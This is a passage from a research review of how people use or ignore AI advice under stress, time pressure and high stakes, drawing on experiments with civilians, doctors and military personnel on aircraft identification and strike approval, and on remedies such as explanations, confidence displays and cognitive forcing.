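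That analysis covered the 27 people whose cortisol, a stress hormone, had clearly risen. Each additional standard deviation of cortisol response was associated with accuracy 1.7 percentage points lower (margin of error 0.3 to 3.1) and a 1.7-point higher chance of using all 40 seconds, which the researchers treat as a sign of time pressure. They had expected stress to do more harm on hard puzzles. In this group it did about equal harm on easy and hard puzzles, though in the full sample the harm was concentrated on the hard ones.

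The same difference in cortisol went with accuracy 4.5 points lower on puzzles where time ran out, and 0.7 points lower on the others, a drop that could be chance. People with higher cortisol who ran out of time were also less likely to answer "yes", so they may have been giving up on solutions they had not yet found. The researchers looked for this pattern only after noticing a hint of it in the data, and had not preregistered their analysis. A crew under attack is both stressed and rushed, so the larger figure may fit its situation better, but it is also less certain.

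Experiments that induce stress and then offer AI advice seem to be rare. *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction* (Yang, Zhu and Rau, 2026) reports one, in which 36 people read a mild, moderate or severe text about a COVID-19 emergency and imagined themselves in it for three minutes. They then planned a schedule and chose supplies for quarantine, first alone and then with advice from an AI called NAO.

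Average trust in NAO, on a seven-point scale, was 4.7 in the low-stress group and 3.7 in the high-stress group. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to its advice. When choosing supplies for other people, the high-stress group switched in 55 per cent of disagreements and the low-stress group in 30 per cent. With 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size, or produced one by chance. Six people in the high-stress group said they were more inclined to consider NAO's suggestions when choosing for others, because they thought it would know better than they did what most people need.

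If the pattern is real, stress can lower people's trust in a machine but lower their confidence in themselves even more, so they follow the machine's advice anyway. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Satterfield and colleagues and by Litaker and Mayhorn, as evidence that stress reduces both trust and reliance. Their own results support only the claim about trust. Because the quarantine questions had no right answers, the study cannot show whether stressed people used the advice well.

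### High stakes

People with more to lose would be expected to try harder, but effort helps only if they have some way to tell good advice from bad. Payment and feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles, but the participants could check those answers themselves. People trying to spot a fake hotel review have much less to check.

*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), the first version of the hotel-review research described earlier, concluded that pressure improves the use of AI advice. Some participants received a flat fee. Others started with a possible bonus and lost part of it for every wrong answer. Each wrong answer took 80 cents from a $2 bonus on "high-stakes" reviews and 10 cents from a $1 bonus on "low-stakes" reviews.

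The evidence for that conclusion was thin. The researchers compared how often people under the two payment schemes switched to right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice, at high and low stakes, with and without explanations from the AI. One of these eight comparisons significantly favoured pressure. People with high stakes and no explanations switched to right advice more often under pressure, but the effect was 0.023 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that the groups do not overlap at all. Two comparisons went significantly the other way, since people with low stakes rejected less of the wrong advice under pressure, with or without explanations.

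Pressure also did not make final answers noticeably more accurate. People on the flat fee got 48 per cent right and people under pressure got 49 per cent, about the same as guessing. Three mistakes in the eight high-stakes reviews were enough to lose the whole bonus, and someone guessing would have made about four.

Haduong and Smith ran a new experiment for the later version, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, and found mostly negative effects. They recruited 302 people through Prolific, instead of 161 through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person now worked under several kinds of pressure, including a possible bonus, a possible loss and a 30-second limit, whereas the first version had compared people on different payment schemes. The researchers do not explain the reversal. They had rejected about three-quarters of the submissions in the first experiment, for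 reasons such as failed attention checks, so the quality of that sample may have been one problem. The simplest explanation is that the original benefit was too small and inconsistent to appear again in a larger experiment.

In the later version, pressure over payment made people spend 40 per cent longer on their first decision but only 10 per cent longer considering the advice. They put most of the extra effort into a judgement they got right little more often than chance. They might have gained more from learning when the classifier tends to fail.

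Professional responsibility may affect people differently from a small bonus. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues, in which pressure from responsibility led to less appropriate reliance on AI. However, the survey recorded only how the managers said they would behave.

### Threatened groups

These experiments tested people working alone, but crews and cabinets decide together. *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) draws on earlier research to argue that individuals, groups and organisations tend to become rigid under threat. They take in less information, rely more on what they already believe and centralise control. They then fall back on familiar responses, which may work well against a familiar threat but badly against a new one.

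Under the theory, whether threat makes a group follow AI more or less depends on whether following it is already a habit. A Patriot crew trained to trust its computer and fire early would do so even more readily under threat. A cabinet that had never used an AI system for a real decision would probably ignore it and turn to its usual advisers, even if the system was right.

Centralised control could also remove a check on the machine, because commanders would not hear dissenters like the Vincennes officer who suggested the aircraft might be an airliner. If a commander under threat listens to fewer people but keeps watching the AI's display, the display gains influence even though nobody has decided to trust it more. An enemy who could predict the group's usual response would also find the group easier to deceive.

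Researchers could test the first prediction by giving teams two equally accurate AI systems, one they had trained with for weeks and one that was new to them, and then threatening the teams with a serious loss. Threat rigidity predicts that the teams would rely more on the familiar system and less on the new one. If they relied more on both systems, or less on both, a general change in trust would be a better explanation.

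### How far the laboratory stands in for combat

A one-minute puzzle and an air-defence engagement both leave little time to check a recommendation, so the laboratory evidence on time pressure is probably a fair guide to what can go wrong at a console, but not to how often it will. Swaroop and colleagues note that their puzzles were new to everyone and required no prior knowledge, whereas a trained crew brings habits and expectations. Time pressure can also come from workload. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists at work feel pressed by the number of samples waiting rather than by a countdown for each one.

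Combat stress is hard to reproduce in experiments because researchers cannot ethically make volunteers believe they are about to die. *Cortisol reactivity to psychosocial stress in vulnerable and grandiose narcissists* describes the Trier test as a way to study mild stress. Fear in combat may be many times stronger and last for days, and soldiers may also be short of sleep. The Melbourne results do not show whether combat fear would have larger effects of the same kind or different effects. Training might also protect soldiers from some of these effects.

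The hotel-review experiments also charged participants the same amount, within a set of reviews, for calling a fake review genuine as for calling a genuine one fake. In combat, the two kinds of mistake can have very different consequences, and a crew that mainly fears being hit may accept a machine's "hostile" but question its "friendly". An experiment that charges 80 cents for either mistake cannot detect this. Researchers could get closer to combat conditions by making one mistake cost ten times as much as the other and recording which kind of advice people stop checking.

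The experiments apply less well to a head of government who has several days to decide. That leader has time to check advice, and the pressure comes mostly from the stakes and the threat, which researchers have studied much less than deadlines.

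## Experiments with cadets, soldiers and officers

Most people in the experiments described so far were students, or members of the public paid small sums to take part online. Armed forces want to know whether their own people would make the same errors when deciding whether an aircraft is hostile or whether to launch a strike that may kill civilians. Researchers have only recently begun to test this, often with cadets, whom they can recruit through an academy.

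### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In the largest experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) asked about 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. Participants learned to tell the two apart by their wings and tails, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which part of the aircraft was hidden.

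After most of these pictures, a supposed team member recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own answer or switch. The team member was either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described the team member as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with no background changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this theory, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, beginners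 trust it too much, and experts know when to check its advice.

The top end of the curve is based on very few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. The 16 per cent figure appears to be the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, the published equation gives about 19 per cent. The evidence that switching rises with a little background is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it falls among experts.

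Some of the advice was also right, so switching did not necessarily mean over-relying on it. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are nearly guessing lose little by following advice that might be better than their own judgement. Participants who got every practice picture right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

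Another analysis supports the theory more directly. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly in practice, and at their switches from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. The share of these switches that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased. People with more background seem to have been better at choosing which advice to follow.

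### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only when an AI gave advice on the five easier pictures, where participants could always work out the answer from what they saw.

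| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch after right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Model estimate: followed wrong advice, when advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are lower than the true error rates because they seem to be based on all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and nobody could be misled. The 702 civilians each saw five easier pictures and got AI advice on about 45 per cent of them, which makes roughly 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 counted. If about half the advice was wrong, the true rates are roughly double, close to the model estimates in the last row. Those estimates cover only trials with wrong advice and adjust for differences such as age, sex and practice score. Their margins of error do not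 overlap (15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians and 4.4 to 12.1 for cadets), so the difference between the groups is probably real.

The same problem is more serious for the figures on rejecting right advice. If half the advice was right, then in both groups about 90 per cent of the right advice led to no switch. A rejection rate that high is hard to believe, but the figure makes sense if it includes people whose first answer was already right.

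The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. If each group did as well on the test pictures before seeing advice as it had in practice, and exactly half the advice was right, the cadets rejected about half of the right advice that contradicted them, and the civilians about four-fifths. This estimate is rough, and a slightly different split between right and wrong advice would change the cadets' figure considerably. But it suggests that the cadets may have made fewer errors of both kinds, whereas Kahn and colleagues conclude that the groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion.

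The cadets' skill may also partly explain why they followed wrong advice less often, since someone who can see that an aircraft is friendly has a good reason to ignore an AI that calls it hostile. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but a score based on five pictures is only a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably doesn't fully account for it.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's education may have helped. Cadets study military technology and decision-making, and the academy teaches all of them about AI. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates what the experiment showed. The researchers neither assigned only some cadets to receive the training nor tested the same cadets before and after it. West Point also selects its students, who may already have been more careful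 when they arrived. Horowitz, who worked on both studies, told Defense One more cautiously that training "could be effective".

In the model, background in AI made no detectable difference to how often people followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for group. This counts against the simplest version of the training explanation, which is that learning about AI protected the cadets. West Point might still teach something that the index of AI background misses, such as a habit of checking.

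The civilians also took part in 2022, before chatbots were in common use. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft by its shape does not depend on technology, which is true, but willingness to believe an AI may have changed in three years. The civilians came from nine countries, and the model does not adjust for country.

The cadets' caution may have had little to do with the adviser being an AI, since they switched about as often after advice from a human analyst. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as less well tested, while the description made little difference to civilians. The description did not predict accuracy in this experiment, but the cadets had no way to know that, and a trainer would want them to pay attention to it.

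### Attitudes and behaviour

Some studies ask officers whether they trust AI, which is easier than testing whether they rely on it. Kahn and colleagues cite two such studies by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow. The 2024 study examined American cadets' attitudes to future war. The 2025 study, conducted in the US military, was a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions that vary in several features at once. According to Kahn and colleagues, the studies found that some military people trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight.

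The West Point cadets had similar views. They were more excited about AI than the civilians and saw more uses for it, but they also worried more about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

These attitudes poorly predicted what people did. The cadets averaged 0.61 on the overall trust scale and the civilians 0.59, but the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. In the model, a person's beliefs about AI also did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. Officers who say in a survey that humans must always check the machine may therefore fail to check it themselves, even if they sincerely believe what they say.

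### Israeli personnel approving strikes

The experiments closest to real targeting took place in Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. They found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

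*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. They had not assumed this result, as the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, treats more deference to AI and more deference to humans as equally open possibilities.

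This is good evidence that the source of a recommendation affects decisions. It is weaker evidence that people misjudged the AI's advice, because a decision to strike has no known correct answer, unlike identifying an aircraft in a picture. Participants may have assumed that a human officer had seen things that were not in the summary, or would have to answer for a mistake. Seeing the underlying information themselves would then have given them less reason to favour the human, and they did favour the human less when they could see it.

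The effect of collateral damage can be explained in a similar way. The more civilians a strike would kill, the surer an officer should be that the target is genuine. Suppose participants thought a target proposed by a human was 90 per cent likely to be genuine, and one proposed by an AI 85 per cent. They would approve both strikes if their threshold was 50 per cent, but only the human's if the likely civilian deaths raised it to 87 per cent. A small, constant doubt about AI could therefore produce a large gap in approval when many civilians are likely to die.

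The second experiment added detail. According to a reader who commented on Schneier's post, its strike scenarios included three pieces of source data that the first experiment lacked. If so, the evidence that detail helped comes from comparing two experiments, whose participants or scenarios may have differed in other ways. Closing the gap is not necessarily an improvement, because source data can make unsound recommendations more convincing as well as sound ones. Only a test with planted errors would show whether officers can tell them apart.

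### Australian cadets and labels on film

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues at the Australian Defence Force Academy tested a simpler kind of help. They showed 81 cadets filmed scenes of about 20 seconds each. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues on foot from 500 metres away, and used a mouse to aim and shoot. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In half the scenes the approaching person produced a rifle or gun, and in the others a camera or phone.

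Each cadet watched 12 filmed scenes. Some scenes had labels like those added by object-recognition software, which could be right or wrong. The first 54 cadets saw clear film, and the labels made no difference. The researchers therefore darkened and blurred the film and tested another 27 cadets, expecting them to need the labels more.

| Correct decisions (per cent) | Right label | Wrong label | No label |
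|---|---|---|---|
| Clear film | 78.6 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Blurred film | 69.4 | 72.2 | 66.7 |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues present these figures as covering one of two sets of scenes, but the figures seem to cover both, because their average matches the accuracy for all scenes. None of the differences between labels was statistically significant.

A null result like this can rule out large effects but not small ones. If each decision is treated as independent, the margin of error on clear film runs from cadets being about 5 percentage points less accurate with right labels than with wrong ones to being about 10 points more accurate. On blurred film it runs from 15 points less accurate to 9 points more. The Australian experiment would clearly have detected an effect as large as that of Shaw and Nave's chatbot, which was about 40 points. But it could easily have missed one the size of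 that at West Point, where cadets followed wrong advice only about 8 per cent of the time.

The design also gave cadets little reason to use the labels. Wrong labels were as common as right ones, so a label carried no information about what the person was holding. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note in a second article on the experiment, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, that they had told participants the labels could be inaccurate. Many cadets said that after noticing one mistake they distrusted every later label, much as Dietvorst's participants lost faith in a forecasting model after seeing it err, though here the distrust was justified. The cadets also had 20 seconds and could usually see for themselves what the person was holding, and some complained that the scenes felt slow.

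Participants did feel that the labels influenced them. When the film was blurred, they said the label had affected their decision negatively in 45 per cent of responses to wrong labels, and that it had helped in 38 per cent of responses to right labels. Either these effects were too small or mixed for the experiment to detect, or people are poor judges of what influences them.

Cadets made more serious errors with the objects people held. In the clear film, by the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when a wrongly labelled person in military clothing held a rifle, and 32 per cent when the same person held an oddly shaped camera. Cadets therefore fired at most of the camera holders in that situation. This conflicts with the researchers' statement that cadets hesitated to shoot, which they base on figures of 96 per cent for withholding fire and 69 per cent for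 shooting. Those figures fit the other results better if they mean that 96 per cent of decisions to hold fire and 69 per cent of decisions to shoot were correct.

A reliable "camera" label might have prevented many of these errors. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest testing labels that are right 80 per cent of the time, which would give cadets a reason to use them but could still mislead them.

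### Why reports from the field look different

Reports from the war in Gaza describe people approving AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds, yet participants in the Israeli experiments were more reluctant to approve targets proposed by an AI than by a human. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of officers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that approvals reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

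The two findings are also compatible. If officers approved 95% of the strikes that human analysts recommended and 88% of those that an AI recommended, an experiment comparing the two would find aversion to AI, while a reporter watching the officers would see them approve nearly everything. People can therefore trust a machine less than a colleague and still check it too little.

If a real difference remains, the experiment itself could have caused it. Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the Israeli participants behaved differently because they knew they were under scrutiny. Personnel who had heard their army accused of rubber-stamping might well want to look careful, particularly about an AI's targets. This explanation fits the second experiment less well, because the gap closed even though participants who wanted to appear sceptical of AI could have kept refusing its strikes.

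Workload may also lead officers to accept AI advice. *Death by Data* (Fitzgerald, 2025) quotes an Israeli analyst who compared target production to a factory, said there was "no time to delve deep into the target", and added that superiors judged staff by the number of targets they generated. An officer with a queue of targets has a reason to accept the system's recommendation, like the hurried puzzle-solvers in the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues.

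Repetition may make people complacent even when they are not rushed. The aircraft experiments lasted ten trials and the Australian one twelve, and the adviser was wrong so often that participants could hardly forget it was fallible. Someone who approves targets for weeks may see few obvious errors, partly because nobody checks afterwards who was in the building. Complacency develops in these conditions, and a short experiment will not produce it.

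Officers may also approve quickly because they have orders to. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out that senior officers are at fault if they write army procedures that call for more trust in an AI than its accuracy warrants. The remedies they propose therefore include processes as well as training and design. An experiment that leaves each participant free to refuse a strike removes the influence of orders and procedures.

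Real consequences could make officers more or less willing to approve strikes. Unlike a participant in an experiment, a commander who refuses a strike in war may later have to explain why an enemy fighter survived to kill someone. But an officer facing real civilian deaths might also look harder at the evidence. An officer could instead shift the blame to the machine, a possibility the Australian researchers want to test with higher stakes.

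Workload, repetition and orders seem the most likely explanations, since earlier research supports workload and repetition, and the Patriot shootdowns illustrate the effect of orders. The three would reinforce one another, because a commander who demands more targets gives each officer more decisions and less time for each. An armed force's own records could help identify the cause if they show how long each approval took and what the officer opened before deciding. Repetition or fatigue would be more likely if approvals became faster over a long shift or campaign while the targets stayed equally complex, and workload and orders would be more likely if approvals became faster on the day a commander raised the quota.

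## Whether people and AI together decide better than either alone, and what helps

If officers approve an AI's targets too quickly, an armed force could slow the approval process, require officers to argue against the AI's recommendations or train them differently. Whether these measures are worth the effort depends on how much the officers improve the decisions. If they catch few of the AI's mistakes and often overrule it when it is right, the force would make fewer errors without their review, although it may have legal or moral reasons to keep them involved.

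Human augmentation means that a person does better with AI advice than without it. Human-AI synergy is harder to achieve, because the person and the AI together must do better than either does alone. Adams, the invented officer, got 70 aircraft right by herself and 78 with the help of a system that got 80 right on its own. This was augmentation because the system improved her score, but it wasn't synergy because the system alone still did better than the two together.

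### How two imperfect judges can beat the better one

A person and an AI system can decide better together than either alone only if they make different mistakes and the person has some ability to tell whose answer is right. Suppose an officer and a system each classify 80 of 100 aircraft correctly as hostile or harmless. If they are wrong about the same 20, they never disagree, and the officer has no reason to change any answer. If they are wrong about different aircraft, they disagree on 40, and an officer who always knew which of them was right would classify all 100 correctly. But if she cannot tell and tosses a coin each time, she gets about 20 of the 40 right, for a total of about 80, which is no better than she would do alone.

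Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into an exact condition. If the officer never changes an answer that she and the system share, the pair gains one case over the system alone each time she overrules it correctly and loses one each time she overrules it wrongly, so the pair beats the system only if more than half of her overrulings are right. By the same reasoning, the pair beats the officer alone only if she is right more than half the time when she gives up her own answer for the system's. Adams was right in three of her eight overrulings and finished two below the system's 80, while Brown was right in six of eight and finished four above it.

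Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. In three studies, doctors and AI together did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and doctors who overruled it were usually wrong. The researchers call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that people rely so heavily on a strong AI that they stop correcting it.

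In those four studies taken together, the doctors kept a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time when the AI could have corrected it, but gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only about one time in seven. These counts suggest that they failed to reach synergy mostly because they followed the AI too little.

### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

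| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the two together did worse than the better of them alone. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used AI systems of equal accuracy on different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were more accurate than the AI (81 per cent against 73), and the two together got 90 per cent right. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were less accurate than the AI (55 per cent against 73), and the two together got 69 per cent right.

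Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. A simpler explanation is that people tend to keep their own answers, which does little harm when they are better at the task than the AI but a lot when the AI is better. The doctors' behaviour in the clinical studies fits this simpler explanation, though both explanations could be true.

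The average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular system, because results varied widely between experiments. It also comes mostly from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, which made up about 85 per cent of the results in the preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). For tasks such as writing or making images, the average was a gain of 0.19, though the interval included zero. A staff drafting a plan with AI may therefore benefit more than an officer approving a target. Where the law requires a person to decide, the machine cannot decide alone, so the more useful comparison may be between people with AI and people without it.

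As AI improves, people have fewer of its errors to correct. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave the same questions to more than 420 online participants and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions covered general knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. The model got 68.9 per cent right, and the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9 per cent. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even a method that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored only about 78 per cent. The researchers' best method of choosing between the two answers scored 69.3 per cent. Specialists would probably have caught more of the model's errors than these participants did.

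### Finding out who was right

Berger and colleagues argue that the poor average partly reflects how experiments are designed. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned whether they had been right. Berger's team divided Vaccaro's 370 results according to whether participants received feedback on outcomes and explanations from the AI.

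| Studies with | Results | Hedges' *g* against the better partner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations were associated with clear losses when people got no feedback and with an apparent gain when they did, though the interval for that gain includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. This pattern makes sense if people need both. Adams might learn from an explanation that the system is working from a cluttered radar picture, but she can learn only from feedback that its answers are usually wrong in clutter.

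The evidence is correlational, however, because none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Researchers who gave feedback may have chosen tasks that suited people better. The direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues added each of the factors that Vaccaro had studied to their model in turn, but this cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded. The 24 results in the last row also come from at most ten studies.

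Feedback can make decisions worse if it doesn't help people tell good advice from bad and only makes them use a good system less, as happened with the forecasting model of Dietvorst and colleagues.

The same distinction applies to the remedies that designers and trainers propose. Making an officer more sceptical or more trusting changes how often she follows the system's advice. But most of Adams's shortfall was what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, which she could reduce only by getting better at telling good advice from bad.

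### Explanations and displayed confidence

Explanations should let an officer spot a bad reason and reject the advice based on it. Checking the reasons takes effort, and *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking was easier than solving the task unaided. A display that marks the altitude readings behind a "hostile" label would probably meet this condition, because an officer can quickly compare them with the aircraft's track, but a list of the weights a classifier gave to a dozen features would not.

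People may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with help from an AI, which explained its answers to only some of them. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency was directly linked to fewer switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But it was also linked to greater trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the decision, both of which were linked to more such switches. The study randomly assigned the explanations but only measured trust and responsibility, so its account of the mechanism is less certain than a direct comparison of the two groups would be.

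Across experiments, explanations have no reliable benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to synergy. Raees and Papangelis counted the effects of common interventions on appropriate reliance and found seven positive, five negative and six cases with no explicit effect. Earlier research cited in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that contrastive explanations, which give reasons for choosing one answer over another, reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

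A confidence figure takes less time to read. An officer could accept a label at 99 per cent and check one at 60 more carefully. But this helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was distributed similarly across its right and wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from displaying confidence. In war, the figure could be most misleading when it matters most, because the classifier may confidently label an enemy aircraft "friendly" if the enemy has learned to imitate a harmless one.

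### Making people answer before they see the advice

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and pauses to interrupt hasty judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the use of such "cognitive forcing functions" with AI to these practices. The functions make a person think before accepting the AI's advice, so she has her own reasoning to compare it with.

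Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ways of presenting AI advice to 199 online participants. Each participant looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Each participant received its advice in two ways, chosen at random. Some ways showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, while others made people answer first, click a button or wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

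When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its advice followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time. With the forcing designs, these figures were 48 and 27 per cent. People without any AI found the right ingredient in 49 per cent of the same cases, so the forcing designs only partly offset the harm from wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show that answering first works better than waiting.

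Across all the meals, forcing barely changed how often people found the right ingredient (57 per cent with it, 56 per cent without). Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, these averages imply that when the advice was right, accuracy fell from about 72 per cent without forcing to 67 per cent with it. That estimate is rough, but it suggests that people also became less willing to use good advice.

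Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the researchers report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Forcing also does not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They did least for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such people improved at finding the right ingredient, but not significantly at getting the whole answer right.

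### Delaying advice or showing it selectively

A system could also give advice only when the officer asks for help or reaches a different answer from the system's. *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with about 80 people each, that tested both arrangements. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 per cent of the time.

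In the first experiment, every participant judged half of the pairs with the AI's advice always shown and half with advice only on request. When they had to ask, they requested advice for only about a quarter of the pairs. Having to ask made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right. It seemed to make them somewhat more accurate when the AI was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

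In the second experiment, participants always saw the AI's verdict. For some pairs of faces they also saw a similarity score, and for others they saw it only if they asked. They asked about one time in eight, apparently when they already doubted the verdict, and even after seeing the score they rejected more of the AI's correct answers.

In the last experiment, each participant judged some pairs without the AI and some with its verdict always shown. For the rest, they answered first, saw the verdict only if it differed from their answer, and could then change their answer.

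| Share of all decisions (per cent) | Advice always shown | Advice shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong although the AI was right | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Wrong along with the AI | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Right | 92.3 | 93.2 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance but leads people to ignore correct advice more often. The first two experiments support the second claim better than the first. However, the table shows the opposite pattern for selective advice. When people saw advice only if they had disagreed with the AI, they made fewer errors when it was right and more when it was wrong. The researchers based their conclusion partly on how often people agreed with the advice they saw. With selective advice, people saw it only after disagreeing with it, so a lower rate of agreement was almost inevitable.

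The extra errors in the second row occurred because no warning appeared when a participant made the same mistake as the AI, so the mistake went uncorrected. An officer working with such a system might come to treat the absence of a warning as confirmation, which would be dangerous if the same decoy had fooled both the officer and the AI.

With selective advice, participants scored slightly above the AI's own 92.5 per cent, but the margin is too small to be good evidence of synergy. In earlier research cited by Kokje and colleagues, mathematically combining one facial examiner's independent ratings with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy, with no person involved in the final step. The two sets of ratings evidently contained different information, and the difficulty is getting a person to combine it well.

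### Adversarial questioning

In adversarial questioning, a colleague or a program challenges the recommendation before anyone acts on it. The questions might include what else could produce the same radar track, or which piece of evidence would most change the assessment. On the Vincennes, the officer who suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner would have been harder to ignore if a procedure had required someone to answer him.

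There is little direct evidence that asking people why a suggestion might be wrong improves their use of AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes an experiment in which asking this reduced over-reliance, but it appears to mean the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who did not test that question. Xu and colleagues tried a weaker version, in which people saw the model's two most likely answers with an argument for each. On questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28 to 38 per cent, about the same as the model's own. Nearly all of the gain came from adopting the model's correct answers, and people caught its errors no more often than chance could explain.

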